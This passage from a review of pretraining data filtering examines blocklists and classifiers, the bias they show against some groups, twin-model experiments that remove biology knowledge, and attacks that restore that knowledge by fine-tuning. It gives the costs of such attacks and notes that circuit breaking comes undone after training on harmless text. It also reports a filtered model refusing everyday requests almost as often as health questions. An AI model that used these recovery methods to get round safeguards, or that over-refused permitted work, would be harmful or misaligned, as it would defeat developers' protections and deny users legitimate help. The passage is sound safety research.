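The researchers chose to use the small fine-tuned model alone. At one threshold, filtering with it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, so accuracy lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. They found no significant loss on harmless tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science, although the mathematics results were noisy.

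The effect is probably real but small in absolute terms. The filtered model got about three more questions in a hundred wrong. Assuming the models guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. These medium-sized models had little weapons-related knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how much the same filter would remove from a larger model. The researchers could also compare several thresholds before choosing one, which tends to make the result look better than it is. They read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

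### Whose text the filters remove

The best-studied blocklist is the one used to filter C4. It began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues counted about 30 million documents removed by the list, which made up 8% of all documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A single banned word removes a document, so longer pages are more likely to be removed whatever their subject.

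Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. The largely sexual groups held only 31% of the documents, and others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of removed documents that used the words "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

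Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets to study how C4's blocklist affects different dialects. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the model assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because a model built on tweets could assign a page to a dialect partly because it contains words that the list bans. African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, and by the same figures it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, so the list is not the main reason such text is scarce. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all.

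Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used a database of 10.8 million people to identify the gender and origin of those named in the text, then counted how many mentions each filter removed. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and their minorities in the West, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. A fastText toxicity classifier removed far fewer mentions, but its rate for Western women was three times its rate for Western men. Part of the reason is pornography, which many developers would want to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

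The filters also flagged different text as harmful. Profanity Check, another common tool, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A developer who chooses one of these filters is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without realizing it.

Quality filters are not a substitute for harm filters. They keep documents that resemble a trusted source, and developers use them mainly to make models more capable. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one on web pages recommended by Reddit users. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged text made up a larger share of what was left.

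A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four filters on sentences that mention gender or regional origin. It also covered three guardrails, which are models that check text while an assistant is in use. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 blocklist had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It had flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. Because this pool leaves out every sentence that all four filters passed, these percentages don't show how often the list would remove such sentences from the web.

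The bias varies widely between filters. The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences in the pool that mentioned Central Americans, while the fastText classifier flagged 8.1% and a larger neural classifier 0.4%. A list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. A developer can reduce the bias considerably by choosing a different filter, provided someone has measured the bias of each.

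Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. One flagged sentence described how to examine a wart by scraping off a little rough skin. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure overstates how often filters go wrong on ordinary text. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, which suggests that some cases have no clear answer.

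Standard capability tests would probably not reveal such losses. If a filter removed every page of African American English from C4, the model would lose 0.07% of its training documents, and its score on an exam like MMLU would hardly change. Dodge and colleagues expect such filtering to harm the people concerned, because the model would handle text by and about them badly.

### Languages other than English

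Both of these audits cover only English, and much of the evidence for other languages comes from moderating chats and messages. *SITO* (2026) reports a test of a commercial safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian texts and 1.3% of harmless English texts. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

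All seven false alarms in Ukrainian were on harmless texts that differed from a harmful one by only a small edit. The service flagged 7 of the 36 Ukrainian texts of this kind, compared with 3 of the 111 in English. It flagged none of the 12 that had been translated into Ukrainian. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer who tests a filter on translated English examples may miss faults that appear in text originally written in the language.

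Staged filters can also fail in a multilingual corpus. If the first stage searches for English terms, it will miss nearly all harmful text in Hausa or Polish, and that text will never reach a classifier. The Latin names of bacteria are the same in many languages, but ordinary words for equipment and procedures are not. A developer can build a separate list and classifier for each language, but this requires labelled examples, and Onuoha and colleagues found that none exist for some harms in some languages. Overall recall could then be 95% even if recall is close to zero in a language that makes up 0.1% of the corpus.

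### Models as curators

Models might be able to screen a corpus that people cannot fully read. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes doing this in rounds. In each round, a developer trains a model on the corpus, has it score every document against a written constitution, and removes those that fail. The next round starts with a new model trained on the remaining documents. Young argues that this model, trained on cleaner data, may judge those documents better. Because each round only removes documents, the process must eventually stop at a corpus in which the latest model fails no documents.

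Young argues that repeating the filtering helps even if the models do not improve. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, then (1 − p)ⁿ of it is left after n rounds. With p at 80%, three rounds would leave 0.8%. The argument is weak because it assumes that p stays constant. A filter run again on the documents it has just passed will flag none of them. A newly trained model will make somewhat different mistakes, but it learned from nearly the same text and applies the same constitution, so it will probably miss much of the same harmful text. Young concedes that returns may diminish, and that a model that has never seen harmful text may be worse at recognising it. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

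Young also gives a lower bound on the share of useful documents that the process keeps. Let S be the share of harmful documents removed, K the share of useful documents kept, U the set of useful documents and B the set of documents that are both useful and harmful. The claimed bound is K ≥ 1 − S·|B|/|U|. But this doesn't account for false positives. If a filter removed only harmless, useful documents, S would be 0, and the bound would wrongly imply that all useful documents were kept. False positives become serious when filtering is repeated. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of the remaining harmless documents in each round, almost 10% of the original harmless documents would be gone after ten rounds.

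Young says people can check the model by sampling the final corpus, since documents are much easier to read than the inside of a neural network. Random sampling would reveal common harms but not rare ones. In the example with 10 billion documents, 5,000 harmful ones remain after the first round, and a random sample of a million would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. If a second round were equally successful, 250 would remain and the chance would fall to 2.5%. Reviewers would most likely find nothing in either case, so they could not tell whether the second round had worked.

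Young points out that sampling also cannot detect harm that comes from combining documents. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics guide may each be harmless but together help someone make a weapon. Reviewers who judge one document at a time would approve all three.

Models can also repair or write text, not just remove it. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a model refine existing documents, which avoids the difficulty of prompting it to invent varied enough text from scratch. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a midtraining data pipeline in which one model drafts problems and explanations from source material and a verifier compares the drafts with published answers. The pipeline also runs any code, has other models judge the drafts, and checks whether separate attempts at a problem reach the same answer.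 It sends failures back for repair and discards those that still fail after a limited number of attempts.

Such checks are convincing where there is an outside standard, such as whether code runs or whether an answer matches a published one. For harm, the usual standard is another model's judgment. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that its cleanest training set is "only 0%" unsafe according to the labelling model used to build it.

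*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes in unusual detail how people stayed involved when a model wrote comments on 51.4 million documents. Six researchers first wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample comments. They then adjusted the instructions of a second model, the judge, until it agreed with their decisions to accept or reject comments about 80% of the time. The judge then helped to choose the model that wrote the comments and to refine its instructions.

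This is a reasonable way to apply a little human judgement to a lot of text, but any mistake in the judge's standards is applied just as widely. Every reviewer was one of the paper's authors, so the judge learned the preferences of one small group. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to tune the judge and also re-examined the classifier's flags, so its systematic errors could affect both checks. Agreement between models is weak evidence when they have learned from similar text. A pretraining run is a more independent check because it measures what the finished model has learned. In Anthropic's study, the training runs showed that a filter had failed despite its excellent results in the classifier test.

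## Pretraining experiments: removing dangerous knowledge

The most direct way to test a filter is to train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered, as Chen and colleagues did. The filter works if the model trained on filtered data does much worse on the removed subject and about as well on others, regardless of how the filter scores as a classifier.

### The twin-model design

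A filtered model and its unfiltered twin need the same network, the same training settings and the same number of tokens. Filtering shrinks a corpus, and a model that trains on less text will know less about every subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one full pass through the remaining text, so that every model saw 550 billion tokens. They explain that matching the models this way lets them attribute the differences they measured to the filter. Comparing two released models from different companies would not support that conclusion, because those models differ in far more than one filter.

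The drawback is the amount of computation required. Each of these models took about 15,600 hours of graphics processor time, so researchers usually train only one model per setting. Two runs on the same data would differ a little by chance, so a small difference between twins doesn't prove that the change in data had an effect.

### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained them on 500 billion tokens of English web text (about 410 million documents), then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text with a larger share of science and question answering. They trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, and used the rest of their compute to train filtered versions.

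The strong filter used only a blocklist. It deleted every document containing at least two of 6,178 terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed the flagged documents to the small classifier, which removed 4.96% of the total. The researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still train on a similar amount of science. They also trained a model with both stages applied throughout. Building and running this filter, the most compute-intensive of the three, took 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

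The strong filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless. Its blocklist includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On labelled test documents, the filter caught 98% of the relevant papers, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was relevant, and its precision on ordinary web text must have been much lower. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted this low precision because they were more worried about failing to catch relevant documents, and they never needed to know what the removed documents said.

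### An exam that models can pass by guessing

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They also gave the options without the questions to three other language models, which still picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. A model that knew none of the biology could therefore score well, which would make an effective filter look weak.

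They made two cleaner versions of the test. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question text, which left 868. The second was a cloze test, which doesn't show the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as its answer. This prevents the model from comparing options, but it works for only 1,076 of the questions because the others depend on seeing the whole list (those with "all of the above" as an option, for example).

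| Accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Cloze test | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The share of measurable knowledge that survives a filter is (F − 25) / (U − 25), where F and U are the percentage accuracies of the filtered and unfiltered twins. On the 868 questions, about half survives either filter. Each of those scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the drop is real, but the two filters' scores are too close to rank. On the cloze test, 16% survives the weak filter and none survives the strong one.

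It is not clear why so much more survives on the multiple-choice questions. Some of it may be leftover knowledge. General knowledge of biology may also help a model rule out wrong options, and the cleaning may have missed some shortcuts. The filtered models also did worse on the shortcut questions themselves, which suggests that spotting those shortcuts takes some familiarity with the subject.

Another possibility was that the filter had removed exam-style text and left the models bad at exams. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training an unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the cause.

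Filtering did little damage to scores on the general tests. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter left it almost unchanged. But these scores are noisy enough that a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with the weak filter beat the unfiltered model by 7 points, and it is hard to see why removing virology would help with that.

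### Durability under further training

Anyone who downloads a model with public parameters can train it further, so its safeguards have to survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the cloze test.

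The filtered models and the model with circuit breaking differed greatly under adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, taken from the same collection used to write the WMDP questions. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models improved but were still clearly below that level at the end.

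Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is probably because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the parameters and only blocks its use. A filtered model has to learn the material from scratch, and Wikipedia articles on other subjects don't teach it.

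Filtering did not perform best in every comparison. Attacks that alter a model's internal activity without changing its parameters were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though they failed on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave the best protection overall.

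O'Brien and colleagues describe the result as resistance and do not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. In the conference version of their paper, they concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra expense. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. A collection of papers alone would presumably cost less, since that sum includes writing the tests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest tens of thousands of dollars.

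### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filter removed facts and left reading comprehension intact, as intended.

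This is a serious limitation because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is only a partial answer because a model may also explain what it finds or combine it with other material. But their test was unusually easy, since each prompt contained the one abstract with the answer in it. A filtered model working alone would first have to know what to look for, and nobody has measured how much the missing knowledge hinders the search.

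Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model whenever the topic appears, whatever the source of the information. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. But none of the defences the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

The same limitation could be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could let only approved users, such as working biologists, connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers.

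### Teaching false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding misinformation to the midtraining data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the removed papers in two ways. One version changed advanced details in ways meant to look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced most of the content with garbled references to school-level cell biology.

Training on the false documents did not work. On multiple-choice questions, the models learned the subject slightly more slowly during fine-tuning attacks. On the other measures, the false documents often raised the scores, which is odd because false statements should not teach true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory errors, so the models never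 acquired a consistent set of false beliefs. An earlier small-scale study at Anthropic had changed models' beliefs with synthetic documents, so a more careful version might do better.

### Removing viruses from protein models

Filtering is already a common safeguard for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Black, Pannu and colleagues (2025) tested it on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. Further training on viral genomes improved the model at some tasks. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, nobody could tell how much of the filter's effect this training had undone.

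In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that had also contributed to *Deep Ignorance*, published the missing comparison between properly matched models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn by filling in hidden letters, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word.

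Their corpus came from a public database of about 50 million sequences, each labeled with the organism it comes from, so the researchers could select viral proteins by label instead of relying on a blocklist or classifier that might make mistakes. The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the corpus. A wider filter removed all viral proteins, or 0.88%. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%.

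Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The largest models also became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The score for this task is a rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the mutations in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is no better than chance. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral tests and left it almost the same on others.

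Wider filters had more effect, but the returns diminished quickly. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences did only about 1.6 times as much damage to viral performance. Removing only some families of viruses mostly hurt performance on those families.

The averages hide large differences between viruses. The retrovirus family accounted for about 77% of the 3-billion-parameter model's decline at filling in viral proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. For the influenza family, nine tests showed almost no change. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the filter's effect on influenza.

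The effect of filtering grew with model size, but further training reversed it. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed and measured how much computation the models needed to match their unfiltered counterparts. The most expensive case, filling in viral proteins at 3 billion parameters, cost between 47 and 79 US dollars in processor time. This training made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

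Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar view in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that further training could in some cases quickly restore knowledge that developers had left out of biological models. They also found that the filtered models' internal representations already contained some useful signals, which a very simple statistical method could extract.

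### Why the conclusions differ

The two teams reached opposite conclusions about the durability of filtering, although their attacks used similar amounts of compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which puts the full attack in *Deep Ignorance* at about 12.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations) and recovery in the largest protein model at between 14 and 24. O'Brien and colleagues called filtering resistant because post-training safeguards fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues judged a similar amount of compute by its price and called filtering fragile.

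The attacks also ran for different lengths. The largest filtered protein model recovered its ability to fill in viral proteins somewhere between 3,000 and 5,000 steps, or about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens. *Deep Ignorance* stopped at 305 million tokens. If the protein team had stopped there, their largest filtered model would still have been behind its unfiltered counterpart on this task. The comparison is rough because an amino acid carries different information from a word, but some of the disagreement may come from when each team stopped.

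Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. They base this on the price of one of the original attack runs, about ten processor-hours at $5 an hour. But those runs only partly closed the gap, so nobody knows what a full reversal would cost. It might take only a few times as long, or it might require text that the original attackers didn't have.

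**Kind of data.** Proteins follow shared physical rules, so a model can learn something about viral proteins from other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues showed this by training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such training. The roughly comparable exam practice in *Deep Ignorance* did not close the gap at all. Many WMDP questions are about particular findings, such as which mutations appeared in a certain experiment, that a model can't work out from general principles. A fact that appears in only one or two papers may also be hard to learn from brief training, whereas a pattern in a protein family recurs in thousands of sequences.

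**Access to the removed data.** The protein attack used exactly the sequences the filter had removed, which are public and already labelled. Maiwald and colleagues don't include the effort of finding these sequences in their estimate, which is reasonable for proteins. O'Brien and colleagues also gave their attackers an expert-selected collection, which a real attacker would have to assemble. Filtering should therefore last longest where the removed material is scarce or hard to recognise. For the same reason, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as to the models.

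*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus by tokens, and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. It then measured their loss on medical research papers, where loss is the average −log p that pretraining lowers. At the largest size, the filtered model matched the loss of its unfiltered twin after training on only about 100,000 tokens of such papers, or some 75,000 words. That is one three-thousandth of the text used in the attack that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted. No model could learn much medicine from a single book's worth of text, so most of this recovery probably came from picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers.

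The protein study also measured recovery with a loss, which may have made recovery look easier than a test of specific facts would have. But this can't be the full explanation, because the largest protein model recovered its average performance on mutation prediction, a practical task, with less than half the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make recovery harder. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that lowered the probability the model assigned to the most clearly medical of the removed documents. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about 20-fold, to 2.09 million, with little effect on general text. The gain grew with model size. The developer needs a good sample of the unwanted text, which the filter already supplies, but doesn't have to find every example.

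### Larger models and other subjects

All of these models are small by current standards. *Deep Ignorance* used 550 billion tokens, compared with 15.1 trillion for the largest K2-Horizon model. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 52.8% on the biology questions, while Llama 3.1, an older model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 72.4%. Filtering may be harder when there is more knowledge to remove.

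The gap between filtered models and their unfiltered twins widens as models grow, which is encouraging in one respect. This happened both when Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens and in the protein study. But the danger depends on what the filtered model can do, however far it trails its twin. In the protein study, the average score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, and by 0.071 over the same range in the models trained without viral proteins. Though the gap widened, the largest filtered model was still better at the task than the smallest unfiltered one.

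*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) gives more reason for caution. The study trained 1-billion-parameter models on corpora with only 3% of the usual text about astronomy, the programming language Rust, or Chinese. The models had to become better at predicting other text before they reached a given level in that subject, and this delay was longest for Rust and shortest for Chinese. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, a filter that misses a few percent of the relevant text may only postpone the knowledge until a more capable model is trained.

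The tests also measure the real danger only indirectly. WMDP tests knowledge of facts that are harmless in themselves, and a person planning an attack would also need practical skill, equipment and judgement. Maiwald and colleagues say that no one has yet established how a change in their scores translates into biological risk. A filtered model might still help a skilled person despite its low score, and a beginner might get little use from an unfiltered model that scores high. Failed attacks on a model are also weaker evidence than successful ones, since a better attack might have worked.

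*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study both removed biology material from the training data, which specialist vocabulary or database labels make fairly easy to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes computer security as a harder case, because the knowledge needed to break into a system overlaps closely with the knowledge needed to defend it. A model trained without that knowledge might be unable to do either. The paper also raises the question of whether models can develop dangerous abilities from text that a filter correctly judged harmless. If they can, even a developer who had read every document in the corpus could not rely on removal alone to prevent those abilities.

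## Label-error experiments: how much missed text a filter can tolerate

If a filter catches 95% of harmful text, it will miss ten times as much in a corpus ten times as large, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. Since developers can't tell what a filter missed in a real corpus, researchers have worked with small models and harmless subjects, where they can add label errors on purpose and measure what the model learns.

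### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities. They tried to remove clinical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Medical text was widely scattered. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, according to the classifier. The document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half the tokens in those were medical. Filtering by document therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical sentences in the documents that pass.

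To filter by token, a classifier first marks the medical tokens in each document. Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of handling them:

- In loss masking, the training program leaves the marked tokens out of the average of −log p that training lowers. Suppose the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". The model can read those words when it predicts "before lunch", but the program never adjusts the parameters to make the marked words more probable.
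- In token removal, the program also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it either. This is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the text.

The classifier needed examples with a label on every token, which nobody had. Rathi and Radford made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. One Claude model described each feature, another picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after the researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average. The program then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active,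 and repeated this until nothing changed. This last step labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, since the words on either side determine whether a word like "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing. On web text, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894, compared with 0.941 for the document classifier.

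The document classifier had the higher F1 score but was the worse filter. Using models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. The two F1 scores measure performance on different tasks, and a document classifier can correctly flag a document even if half of its text is harmless.

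### What the filtered models could do

Rathi and Radford express a filter's effect as a compute slowdown. They take the filtered model's loss on medical papers and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the compute used for the model trained on filtered documents, and less than one seven-thousandth of the compute used for the model trained with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

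The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line below the model sizes that Rathi and Radford measured. When developers match the amount of text to the size of the model, training compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, while the smallest model in the main series had 61 million. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a model of about 330 million. Rathi and Radford also point out that measuring by loss favors loss masking, because the method intervenes directly on the prediction of medical tokens.

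They therefore gave the largest models other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering left the models close to chance. The difference was clearer in free answers to common health questions. A judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers correct a tenth to a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model's. One token-filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. Document filtering had a milder effect.

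Token removal also held up better against an attacker who trains the model further. After token removal, restoring the unfiltered model's loss on medical text took 13 times as many training tokens as it did after RMU, an unlearning method applied to a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

Filtering has to start early to have this much effect. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. Filtering only the midtraining data would probably have a much smaller effect than these results suggest.

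One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a subject to refuse questions on it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the largest models to refuse health questions but answer everyday requests. After token removal, the model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

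Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would fit the poor result for document filtering, which leaves many medical words in the corpus. It would also limit a developer's control. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so it might be hard to train them to answer questions about one and refuse those about the other.

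### Making the labels worse

To measure the effect of labeling errors, Rathi and Radford flipped each label from their best classifier with probability r, in both directions. The classifier agreed with the reference labels on a fraction a = 0.89 of tokens, so the error rate after flipping is 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a). Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error rate. Small increases in error from the 11% starting point made filtering much less effective, but once the error rate was already high, further mistakes made little difference. The filter that produced the 7,000-fold slowdown had that 11% error rate, and the reference labels are themselves noisy, so an imperfect filter can still have a very large effect.

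A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes anything slightly suspicious. This removes nearly all the unwanted text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model may still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. When Rathi and Radford removed more of the corpus, the models got worse at everything, but the trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge improved as the models grew.

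They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough compute. I would not rely too heavily on this conclusion.

The evidence is indirect because the researchers varied the threshold of their best classifier. A poor classifier gives some medical text very low scores, so a developer who lowered the threshold enough to catch that text would also remove a huge amount of other text.

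Token classifiers were also only slightly worse when trained on labels for whole sentences or documents instead of individual tokens. When a weak model supplied the labels, a stronger token classifier trained on them outperformed the weak model, but a stronger document classifier did not.

Random flips also differ from a real filter's mistakes. Flipping 5% of the labels exposes isolated words throughout the medical text, while a real filter tends to miss whole kinds of document, such as those in another language or those that avoid technical terms. A complete set of instructions probably teaches a model more than the same number of scattered words, so a real filter's misses could be worse than random flips at the same error rate.

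### Routing knowledge to a removable part of the network

Developers can also accept that some text will have no label and try to control where in the network the model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter that would improve the prediction. Gradient routing blocks or weakens the adjustments outside a chosen region of the network when the text carries a label such as "virology". After training, the developer deletes that region.

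This can work with incomplete labels because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled text builds features in the region that help predict virology text. Those features also activate on unlabelled virology text and help predict it, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Much of what the model learns from the missed text therefore ends up in the region too, and is lost when the region is removed.

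Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories. They tried to remove stories that mentioned forests or trees, but labelled only some of them. Whenever labels were missing, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

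In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to one region. They deleted the region, repaired the model with a little general text, and then retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back. The model's loss was still 0.182 higher than before on virology text, compared with 0.032 on general web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation only reduced the virology increase to 0.171, so the region had absorbed more than the words on the list.

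Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and divide the training text into three groups:

| Training text | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Runs the whole network, but adjusts only the reserved parameters |
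| Confidently labelled as harmless | Switches the reserved parameters off and adjusts the others |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Trains the whole network as usual |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Training on harmless text with those parameters switched off prepares the rest of the network to work without them.

### Measuring leakage

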